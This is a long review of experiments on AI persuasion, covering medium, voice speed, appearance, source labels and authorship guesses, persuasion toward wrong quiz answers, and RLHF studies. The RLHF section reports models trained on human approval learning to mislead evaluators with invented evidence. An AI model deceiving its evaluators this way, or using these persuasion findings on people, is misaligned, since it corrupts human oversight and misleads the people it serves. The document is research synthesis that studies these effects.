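Neither OpenAI nor Moore and colleagues gave people the same AI-written argument as text, as synthetic speech and as a video of an avatar (a computer-generated speaker). Such an experiment would need to leave captions and transcripts out of the audio and video versions. A recording of a person reading the script would show whether any difference came from hearing the argument or from the synthetic voice. Researchers would also have to choose between giving readers only as much time as the clip lasts, as Chaiken did, and letting them stop when they like, which is closer to how people read outside an experiment.

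Such an experiment would need about 2,450 people for each version to detect a 2-point difference between two media four times out of five, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. About 880 per version would be enough if researchers also asked about people's views beforehand and those answers correlated at 0.8 with the later ones. They would also need several arguments, some easy and some difficult, because in Chaiken's experiment the difficulty of the script determined whether text or video was more persuasive.

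## The speaker's face, voice and manner

Two recordings of the speed-limit argument can have the same words, but the doctor might sound sure of herself in one and hesitant in the other, or speak much faster in one. Anyone who builds an AI speaker can choose its voice, pace, appearance and manner separately from its script. Most of the evidence on voices comes from human speakers, but it gives some idea of how much these choices matter.

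### Trying to sound persuasive

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, had untrained speakers read a text aloud twice without changing the words, once as they normally would and once trying to persuade a listener. Each listener heard one recording and rated their attitude toward the product or task on a seven-point scale.

| What the speaker recommended | Speakers | Listeners | Attitude after normal reading | Attitude after persuasive reading |
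|---|---|---|---|---|
| A television | 24 | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 |
| A television | 49, including the first 24 | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| A short psychological task | 45 | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 |

The gaps are equivalent to about 3 to 6 points on a 0–100 scale, and the first only just reached significance (p = .049). In a fourth experiment, 1,313 people chose which of two tasks to do. After a persuasive reading, 81% chose the one the speaker recommended, compared with 76% after a normal reading. That experiment used only two speakers, so its result may not apply to many other speakers.

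In the third experiment, listeners were more likely to say that a speaker was trying to persuade them after hearing a persuasive reading, but the reading still worked. In the first two, some listeners learned that the manufacturer had paid the speaker, or heard the speaker admit to wanting to convince them. These listeners liked the television less, but the persuasive reading helped about as much as it did without the warning.

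Van Zant and Berger think a persuasive reading works because it makes the speaker sound confident. Listeners rated these speakers as more confident, and those who gave higher confidence ratings also liked the product or task more. But some listeners may have rated the speaker as confident because they had come to like the product or task.

No single vocal feature seemed to matter much in the recordings. When people tried to persuade, they spoke louder, varied their volume more and raised their pitch. Only volume and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. Accounting for both reduced the effect of the persuasive reading from 0.10 to 0.09 standard units, so most of the effect remains unexplained. In a later set of recordings, made with clip-on microphones, the persuasive readings were just one decibel louder on average.

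Pitch at the end of a recording didn't predict attitudes either, although *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion* (2024) reports that a falling pitch makes speakers more persuasive under some conditions.

### Fast talkers

Miller and colleagues found in 1976 that people who spoke faster seemed more credible and were more persuasive. Later studies got different results, which is why O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval for speech rate is so wide.

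Fast speech might persuade people for two main reasons. Listeners may take it as a sign that the speaker is competent, in which case it should help almost any message. Or it may leave them less time to think. In that case, speed should help weak or unwelcome messages, because listeners will miss some of the flaws and come up with fewer objections. It should hurt strong or welcome messages, because listeners will miss some of the merits and think of fewer reasons of their own to agree.

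The psychologists Stephen Smith and David Shaffer tested the effect of speaking speed in 1991, shortly after the US raised its legal drinking age to 21. According to the blog post *How To Speak Persuasively* (2011), students heard a slow, medium or fast argument for or against keeping the age at 21. When they disagreed with the message, fast speech persuaded them most and slow speech least. When they agreed with it, the order reversed. If students had simply taken speed as a sign of competence, fast speech should have helped in both cases.

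In 1995 Smith and Shaffer varied argument strength as well as speaking speed, comparing 180 words a minute with 220. Fast speech narrowed the gap between strong and weak arguments whether the topic was moderately or highly relevant to listeners, so it seems to have interfered with their thinking. But it increased persuasion overall only when relevance was moderate. This suggests that less involved listeners also used speed as a shortcut, so both explanations may be partly right.

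Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, point out that most earlier studies compared only two speaking speeds. Their first experiment used four, with 332 Canadian undergraduates. Software changed the speed of one woman's recording without changing her pitch. She argued for a plan to cut tuition fees for students who work part-time for their university, using either strong arguments (such as smaller classes) or weak ones (such as a better-looking campus). The last column shows roughly how much of the variation in students' attitudes to the plan came from the strength of the arguments.

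| Words per minute | Speaker's perceived confidence (1–7) | Variation explained by argument strength |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2.95 | 3% |
| 148 | 4.70 | 15% |
| 192 | 5.89 | 10% |
| 197 | 5.39 | 6% |

Argument strength mattered most at 148 words a minute and least at the slowest speed, perhaps because the slow speech bored students. Faster speech also made students more favourable to the plan. Their ratings were roughly a point higher on a seven-point scale for the fastest version than for the slowest.

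The drop at the top of the range is harder to believe. The two fastest versions differ by only five words a minute, which few listeners would notice, yet perceived confidence fell by half a point. Both were also slower than the fast speech in Smith and Shaffer's 1995 experiment. But Guyer and colleagues found the same general pattern when they pooled six studies with 3,958 participants and a wider range of speeds. Confidence and careful thinking increased with speed at first, then levelled off or fell.

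How confident the speaker sounded didn't explain why argument strength mattered more at some speaking speeds than at others. A speaker can therefore sound confident without making her audience think harder about what she says.

These results suggest that people with weak arguments have more to gain from talking fast than people with strong ones. Speeding up a synthetic voice takes only a change of setting. Readers are less exposed to this tactic because they set their own pace, even when a chatbot replies instantly.

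### Faces and clothing

Some speech-rate experiments showed the speaker as well as playing the voice, and Guyer and colleagues warn that what people saw may have distorted the results. Voice can likewise distort experiments on faces, since an attractive speaker might persuade more people than a plain one reading the same script by delivering it more fluently. Avatars make it easier to separate the effects of face and voice, because researchers can pair several faces with a single recording. But avatars with different faces may also differ in how human they look or how well their lips match the words.

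Researchers can control a robot's appearance in a similar way. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected the humanoid robot Pepper to GPT-4 Turbo. In one version, Pepper wore nothing. In another, it wore a formal jacket and glasses meant to suggest competence. In the third, it wore the same outfit, and its instructions described it as a professional adviser dressed that way. Participants divided money among fictional charities and lessons among school subjects, and set the proportions of ingredients in a meal. After each task, the robot argued for giving more to the option they had given the least.

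| Robot | Suggestions accepted | Average increase for the recommended option | Perceived persuasiveness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clothes | 6 of 12 | 46% | 4.67 |
| Jacket and glasses | 7 of 12 | 22% | 4.17 |
| Jacket and glasses, and told about them | 9 of 12 | 37% | 5.17 |

This was a pilot study with 12 people, four for each version of the robot. The three versions rank differently on each measure, which is unsurprising with so few people, and Vonschallen and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions. Two unusually large changes may account for the unclothed robot's 46%.

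In her interview, one woman said the robot wasn't persuasive at all because it felt "too robot-like", yet she had accepted all three of its suggestions. She may have been persuaded without noticing, or just been polite, since agreeing had no consequences for her. The participants' broader attitudes to the topics showed no sign of changing.

### A second AI that is persuaded

An AI speaker can also be joined by a second AI. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether people conform to another AI that seems to be in the same position as they are. They recruited 480 people in Japan for text chats in which GPT-4.1 encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. A quarter talked only to the persuader. For the rest, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the chat and began by doubting the advice.

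In two of the conditions, Yuu came to agree with the persuader in the third of five turns. In one of these, participants first had what the researchers call an icebreaker, a friendly chat with Yuu about another habit, such as exercise or sleep. In the last condition, participants also had the icebreaker, but Yuu never agreed with the persuader.

Participants rated the persuader 0.37 to 0.40 points higher on a five-point scale when Yuu, the companion, was persuaded than when it wasn't. However, none of the three groups with Yuu differed significantly from the group without it. The ratings therefore don't show that adding a companion helps the persuader, because the whole difference could come from an unpersuaded companion lowering the ratings.

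Attitude change, also on a five-point scale, points more clearly to damage. Sasaki and Inaba's comparisons between the groups imply these differences from the group without Yuu:

| Condition | Attitude change compared with no companion | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Yuu persuaded, after an icebreaker | +0.27 | No |
| Yuu persuaded, no icebreaker | −0.16 | No |
| Yuu not persuaded, after an icebreaker | −0.36 | Yes |

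The only reliable difference from the control group is a drop in persuasion. The gain of 0.27 points might be real, since an effect of that size is easy to miss with groups of 120 people, but a persuader couldn't rely on it. When Sasaki and Inaba write that a persuaded companion "significantly improved" persuasion, they are comparing that companion with the one who held out, not with the control group.

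They also report that participants' acceptance of the advice jumped in the third turn, when Yuu came to accept it. But acceptance was lower than in the group without Yuu during the first two turns, while Yuu was still raising doubts, so part of the jump may only have made up for that earlier deficit. Participants gave these ratings after the chat, with the conversation in front of them, and had practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about.

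The measure of attitude change has a flaw too. Before the chat, participants said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said what they would like to do. Many people would like to eat better than they do, so a score could rise even if the chat had no effect. This inflates the change in all four groups but shouldn't by itself create differences between them.

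### Warmth, rapport and listening

The results of the icebreaker chat are some evidence that rapport matters. When Yuu was persuaded, participants who had chatted with it beforehand changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more than those who hadn't, though both groups rated the persuader about the same. But the rapport was with Yuu, the companion, not the persuader. The chat also gave participants five extra turns to think about their lifestyle, which may have made them more open to advice about meals.

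In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) varied the persuader's manner. They had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5. They instructed the model to act like either an extrovert or an introvert, and to argue for or against the proposal.

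| Outcome | Extroverted AI | Introverted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| Perceived persuasiveness (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Opinion change towards the AI's side | 0.198 | 0.200 |

People found the extroverted AI clearly warmer, but it was no more persuasive on either measure. The planned sample was large enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a smaller advantage. The conversations were in text, and a friendly voice or a smiling face might be more persuasive.

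The AI's agreement with participants affected the ratings more than personality did. Participants rated the AI as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their own opinion more when it didn't. Here too, ratings are a poor guide to attitude change, although the experiment exaggerates the contrast. If random error makes someone's first answer too negative, her second will tend to be more positive even without a persuasive message. When she has chatted with an AI arguing in favour between the two answers, this shift looks like persuasion, and the experiment had no control group to correct for it.

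In an experiment with video conversations, high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make speakers more persuasive. Deep canvassing, which also involves listening, made AI less persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study. These results suggest that human speakers may not gain a persuasive advantage from being able to show real interest in the other person. Listening may still help a speaker by keeping people in a conversation they would otherwise leave, and experiments with paid participants could easily miss this benefit.

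## Labels and beliefs about who wrote the argument

A website can publish the same speed-limit argument with a line saying that a road-safety researcher wrote it or a line saying that an AI did. This line is a source label, and whoever it names is the stated author. The stated author may not be the actual author, and readers who see no label may guess who wrote the argument. The stated, actual and guessed authors need separate names because people can like an AI-written argument that they would have liked less if they had known an AI wrote it.

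### Crossing the actual and the stated author

Researchers can separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the label by showing one argument by a person and one by an AI, each under both labels. The average ratings below, on a 0–100 scale, are invented.

| | Label says a person wrote it | Label says an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 60 | 54 |
| An AI wrote it | 63 | 57 |

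The AI's argument scores 3 points higher than the person's under either label, and the AI label lowers either argument's score by 6 points. If researchers used only truthful labels, they would see only a 60 for the person's argument and a 57 for the AI's, and might conclude that the AI writes less convincingly.

Researchers can measure a label's effect with a single row of this table, as most of the experiments below do. Without a label, readers may guess who wrote the argument. Researchers can record these guesses but can't assign them at random, so the effects of guesses are much harder to study than the effects of labels.

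### Labels that lower ratings

Karinshak and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write messages encouraging people to get vaccinated against Covid-19, and compared them with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Chang, Cai and Zhao summarise the results in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025). Without labels, people rated the AI messages as better and more persuasive than the CDC's. When labels identified the sources, people preferred the CDC's messages and trusted the AI's less. Some of this reversal may come from trust in the CDC rather than distrust of AI. GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

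In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) changed only the label on each text. They had GPT-4 write arguments of about 100 words on health, finance and politics, each either telling a story or giving statistics. The arguments were about imaginary things, such as a stomach drug called Celunova, so that nobody could already have an opinion about them. Each of the 199 British participants read the arguments under one of four kinds of label. For the drug, the label gave the source as an AI, an AI trained on medical data, an average UK citizen or a medical doctor.

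| Topic | AI | Expert AI | Average citizen | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 73.2 |

The plain AI label scored 12 to 15 points below the average citizen label, although the gap on politics just missed significance (p = .055). The expert AI label scored significantly below the human expert label on all three topics.

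Participants read a dialogue in which Diane shows Robert a post about Celunova, and then estimated how likely Robert was to take the drug. These numbers are therefore predictions about Robert, not the participants' own views. Someone who was happy with an AI's advice might still expect Robert to distrust it. The question also repeated the label ("Given this AI-generated post..."), which made it hard to ignore.

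A label can also be evidence about the claims in an argument. One of the Celunova arguments is about Maria, a teacher whose stomach trouble cleared up when she took the drug. If an AI generated the post, Maria may not exist, so it is reasonable to give her story less weight. If readers reason this way, an AI label should hurt stories more than statistics. Teigen and colleagues found a significant interaction of this kind only in politics, where the expert AI scored 74.3 with statistics and 46.9 with a story. But they had about 25 people for each combination of label and argument, so they could easily have missed an interaction outside politics.

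An AI label can also make human writing seem less persuasive. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, had 232 office workers read human-written emails in which one employee advised another. For half the readers, the sender's sign-off included "(Edited by ChatGPT)". Readers estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, before and after seeing the exchange. The note reduced the change in their estimates by about 7 points on a 0–100 scale. A reliable sender increased the change by 21 points and a strong argument by 19. The note didn't significantly alter either effect, so readers still distinguished good advice from bad when they thought ChatGPT had edited it. However, as in Teigen and colleagues' experiment, they were predicting what someone else would do.

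Chang and colleagues asked people about their own reactions and found that the label had much less effect. They showed 480 American smokers either ChatGPT-written messages about lesser-known risks of smoking, such as blindness, or an unrelated text about tobacco plants. They attributed the smoking messages either to "artificial intelligence" or to a coalition of experts and creative writers. Smokers found the AI a less credible source, but the label had no significant effect on how effective they thought the message was, how they saw the risks or whether they intended to quit. The result for intentions is not very informative, because the messages didn't significantly raise them under either label. The result for perceived risk is more informative, because the messages did make the risks seem greater and the AI label could have weakened that effect.

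*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

### Policy messages under three labels

The most informative test of labels on written arguments measured readers' own attitudes. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies: geoengineering, importing prescription drugs, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They chose policies from Anthropic's dataset that were neither widely discussed nor polarising, so that people would be open to persuasion, and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand.

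Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. A third were told that the information came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and a third that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy". The rest saw it described only as "information".

Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The study had no control group, so the messages may not have caused all of this rise, but its absence shouldn't affect the comparison between labels.

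| Comparison | Difference in attitude change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label vs human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label vs no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

Neither difference was significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they were in their view or whether they would share the message. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so most hadn't overlooked it.

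Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison with no label is the relevant one for policy, because most proposals would label AI text and leave human text unmarked. At the lower end of the interval, an AI label would remove 1.73 points, or just under a fifth of the average shift. An effect of that size could matter across a whole electorate, but most of the persuasion would remain.

This may be partly because many readers already suspected an AI. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The 31% would have learned nothing new from an AI label. In Bai and colleagues' experiment in late 2022, by contrast, about 94% of readers thought people had written the unlabelled AI messages. The question may have been worded differently in the two studies, but ChatGPT's arrival between them could also have made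 people more likely to suspect an AI.

When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the people who didn't believe their label, the AI label's deficit against the human one grew to 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10). The deficit may have grown because labels work when people believe them, but excluding people after they have read the message can also create a difference by itself. The researchers removed 57 people who doubted the human label and only 29 who doubted the AI label. If readers who thought the "policy expert" sounded like a machine were also harder to persuade, removing them would raise the human-label group's average even if the label had no effect.

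Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points (−5.80 to −0.46). Age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested, and the result only just remained significant after they adjusted for the number of tests (p = .044). Party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no significant difference. The age result is plausible, but another study should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

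All of these results come from Americans recruited in 2024 through an online platform whose users are relatively familiar with AI text. Gallegos and colleagues also note that their messages were factual and logical, and they suspect that a label would weaken a personal appeal written by AI more than it weakened these. That seems right for cases like Maria's, where the label casts doubt on whether the person exists.

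### Why the studies disagree

Sample size alone can't explain the conflict. Teigen and colleagues had only about 50 people per label, so their estimates are imprecise. But a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the AI and average-citizen labels on health runs from about 6 to 25 points, entirely above the largest deficit consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' data.

Gallegos and colleagues raise the possibility that the word "expert" cancelled out a dislike of AI. This is a more obvious explanation, but Teigen and colleagues' results count against it. Their expert AI label did not score significantly higher than their plain AI label, and it still scored 11 points below the political analyst. The closest comparison in Gallegos and colleagues' newer study, between an expert AI and a policy expert, produced a gap of 1 point.

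*The Effects of Source Credibility*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, combined experiments that attributed the same message to either a credible source or a discredited one. It expressed the difference in persuasion in standard deviations (d).

| What the audience brought to the message | Effect of a credible source (d) | In points, if the standard deviation is 25 |
|---|---|---|
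| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 19 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 12 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 8 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 6 |

Sources matter most when people have little other information. People have no prior opinion about Celunova, so Teigen and colleagues' experiment belongs in the top row. The 19-point gap between its medical doctor and its expert AI is close to the expected gap between a credible and a discredited source, based on the meta-analysis.

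The meta-analysis also makes the null result of Gallegos and colleagues more informative. They chose policies on which people had weak views, where a source should have the most influence. An AI label had little effect there, so it will probably have even less on abortion or gun control. Even if most participants already had some attitude to these policies, a discredited source should have made a difference of 6 to 8 points, and the data rule out anything above 3.

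This doesn't mean that people ignore sources. The meta-analysis included only experiments whose audiences found one source less credible than the other. In 2024, people may have considered an expert AI nearly as credible as a policy expert, so the labels would have given them little reason to respond differently. If so, a scandal about inaccurate AI advice could make the AI label much more damaging. Kumkale and colleagues also argue that people without a prior attitude rely on the source mainly when they can't form a view from the message itself. Evidence-heavy policy messages give them plenty of information for forming a view.

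The remaining difference is whom the questions were about. The two experiments with large label effects asked people to predict what a fictional character would do, while Chang and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues asked people about themselves. The effects may be larger for fictional characters because people believe that others distrust AI more than they themselves do. But the characters also faced choices on which readers had no views, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the topic and how much from the question. Researchers could find out by asking the same readers for both their own attitude and a prediction of someone else's.

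Ratings of the message itself fell under an AI label in Karinshak and colleagues' experiment but not in Chang and colleagues'. In both, people rated the AI lower on trust or credibility. An AI label therefore seems to affect people's opinion of the source more reliably than their opinion of the argument.

### Labels in conversations

Telling people they are talking to an AI has also made little difference in conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a language model argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. They described the model to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Participants became less confident in their beliefs, and the description made no significant difference. They already had firm views, so the meta-analysis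 would predict a fairly small effect of the source.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. It also requires publishers to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, but text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026.

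*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a label that identified the chatbot as an AI and carried the EU's mark for AI-generated content. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after a conversation without the label and by 13.1 points after one with it. A preplanned test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also had little or no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative it seemed, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it.

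This result makes it even less likely that the word "expert" explains the null result for policy messages. But people who talk to a chatbot may assume it is an AI anyway, in which case the label adds nothing. Testing the label where people expect a human, such as in a text message from a campaign, would be more informative.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found a much larger effect of disclosure. They turned written debates involving language models into audio, with similar male voices for both sides, and played them to three groups. Listeners who didn't know that an AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time. The figure was about 34% for those who knew that at least one debater was an AI but not which, and about 35% for those who knew exactly which debaters were AIs. Listeners in the two informed groups were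 also more critical of the AI's arguments.

Each group had only five people, so one or two easily persuaded listeners could account for much of the gap. The percentages also come from asking people whether they had changed their minds, but the uninformed group's agreement before and after shifted only slightly in most debates. The experiment suggests that suspicion might make people as critical as certainty does, but it's far too small to outweigh studies with hundreds of participants.

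### Labels about bias and motives

A label that only identifies an AI as the writer doesn't show whether the AI is biased or what it is trying to achieve. Labels that include this information seem to have more effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people were less persuaded when the researchers told them that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Van Zant and Berger's listeners also liked a television less when they learned that the manufacturer had paid the speaker.

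In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three-round conversations. It was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. The model was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so a warning about bias, which can protect people from misleading arguments, can also lead them to reject accurate ones.

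Even a specific warning may change people's opinion of an AI more than it reduces the AI's influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A plain AI label had no significant effect on how people saw the system. Labels that warned about flattery made people trust it slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but they had limited effect on how far people followed its advice and didn't make them feel less understood. Users who enjoy being agreed with may accept that the AI flatters people and still think it is right about them.

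### Guessing who wrote it

People often see no label and must guess who wrote a text. For the master's thesis *Perceived Persuasiveness of AI-Generated vs. Human-Written Texts Among Ukrainian Young Adults*, Tuzko (2026) had 123 people each rate four unlabelled texts. Excluding those who weren't sure, participants identified the author correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Their most useful clue was whether a text seemed detached from the realities of the war. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 697 people also struggled to tell tweets by GPT-3 from tweets by people.

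Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) argue in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* that people use unreliable rules of thumb to identify AI-written text. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give two possible examples in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. People in their debates were more likely to think an opponent was human if that person or model wrote in an easy style or used words like "I" and "my", although the evidence for both was borderline (p = .05 and .07). Neither clue is reliable, because anyone can ask a model to write simply and in the first person, and many people write stiffly.

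In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated a topic such as school uniforms with GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) when they debated GPT-4 with these details than when they debated a human without them. For example, a 50% chance would rise to 64%. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant.

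The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding that a calculation error had produced a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.07. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat ordinary debaters, but not how much the details contributed.

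Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, perhaps because the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at a time and to avoid addressing its opponent directly. But they correctly identified only 52% of human opponents and mistook the rest for AIs.

### Why a guess may not affect the verdict

Readers in Tuzko's study rated texts lower when they thought an AI had written them, whether or not that was true. The actual author made no difference to the ratings. Suspecting an AI may have led readers to mark a text down, or readers who found a text bland may have decided for that reason that an AI wrote it.

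An invented example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose 60 readers like an unlabelled text and rate it 70, while 40 dislike it and rate it 40. A quarter of those who like it guess that an AI wrote it, compared with three quarters of those who dislike it.

| Guess | Readers who like it | Readers who dislike it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| A person wrote it | 45 | 10 | 65 |

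The readers who guess that AI wrote the text rate it 15 points lower, although nobody's guess affects their rating. A feature of the text can also cause both the low rating and the guess. For example, if a text about life in Ukraine never mentions the war, readers may find it unconvincing and also suspect that a machine wrote it.

Salvi and colleagues found the opposite relationship in their debates. People who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%). The researchers suggest that conceding a point to a machine may be less embarrassing than conceding it to a person. But they also point out that people may have taken an opponent for an AI because the arguments were so good. Apparently, people can guess "AI" either because an argument impressed them or because it bored them, depending on what they expect a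 machine to sound like.

To find out whether readers' guesses about who wrote an argument affect how they judge it, researchers have to vary those guesses at random. Randomly assigned labels do this, and most readers believe them, but being told who wrote a text may feel different from suspecting it. De Wynter and Yuan came closer to creating suspicion when they told one group that an AI was taking part without saying which debater it was. Researchers could similarly tell half of several hundred readers that some of the texts in the study came from an AI, then measure everyone's attitudes.

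## Whether audiences can tell sound arguments from unsound ones

Researchers can't score a reader as right or wrong for accepting an argument for a 30 km/h speed limit, because the question has no known correct answer. To test whether people resist bad arguments, they use questions with known answers, such as trivia, and have someone argue for the right or wrong answer. This doesn't measure soundness directly, since a bad argument can support a true answer. But an argument for a false answer nearly always contains a false claim, a gap in its reasoning or a misleading omission, so people who accept it have usually missed a flaw.

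### A quiz partner who may be lying

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some people took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more by persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

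People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table gives the accuracy of the others.

| Partner | When the partner argued for the right answer | When the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. The human partners moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

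These figures understate how well people told true advice from false. People working alone answered about 70% of questions correctly, so a partner had fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to overturn. Claude's true advice corrected about 41% of the wrong answers, while its false advice overturned about 22% of the right ones. For human partners, the figures were 26% and 11%, so Claude was more persuasive in both directions. With either partner, true advice was about twice as effective as false advice. This may be because people who choose a wrong answer are often guessing and have little reason to defend it.

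At these rates, an adviser like Claude would have to argue for the right answer about 55% of the time for people to do better than they would alone. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, on partly different questions, found a similar imbalance. The model raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for a wrong one.

Quiz takers also became about 14 points less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice from the first question to the last, but showed no significant decline in following its right advice. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% before. These people may have known more and needed advice less, but the same experience with a human partner made no difference to how often people followed that partner's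 advice.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human partners wrote about 14. Claude also used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and Liu and colleagues estimate that these words accounted for part of its advantage. That fits the evidence that people miss more errors in assertive answers, though nobody varied these words while keeping the rest of the message the same.

### Training on human approval

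Claude argued for wrong answers because the researchers told it to, but a model can also learn to defend wrong answers convincingly without being told to. Developers often train language models on human feedback, using people's ratings to reward the model for answers that people would rate highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, this training can reward the model for producing more of them.

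Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs. Human evaluators judged each model's output from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

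The main measure is the false positive rate:

false positive rate = wrong answers that people accept / all wrong answers

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers before training and 100 after. If evaluators accept 40 of them before training and 65 after, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 65%. The rate is calculated only from wrong answers, so it can rise while the model's accuracy stays the same.

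Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rows for passages start from different figures.

| Task | What the training rewarded | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | Predicted human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage | Predicted votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
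| Programs | Passing two simple tests, like those people write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three set-ups, but the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first set-up, after the models were trained, evaluators made the wrong call 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, it argued more consistently for a single answer. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one example, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

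When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of approval, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than training in general, caused the problem. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small (7 billion parameters) and date from 2023. The evaluators also had little time, and people who could read the whole passage might have caught more errors.

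### Two AIs on opposite sides

One proposed remedy is to have a second AI argue for the other answer. AI safety researchers suggested such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

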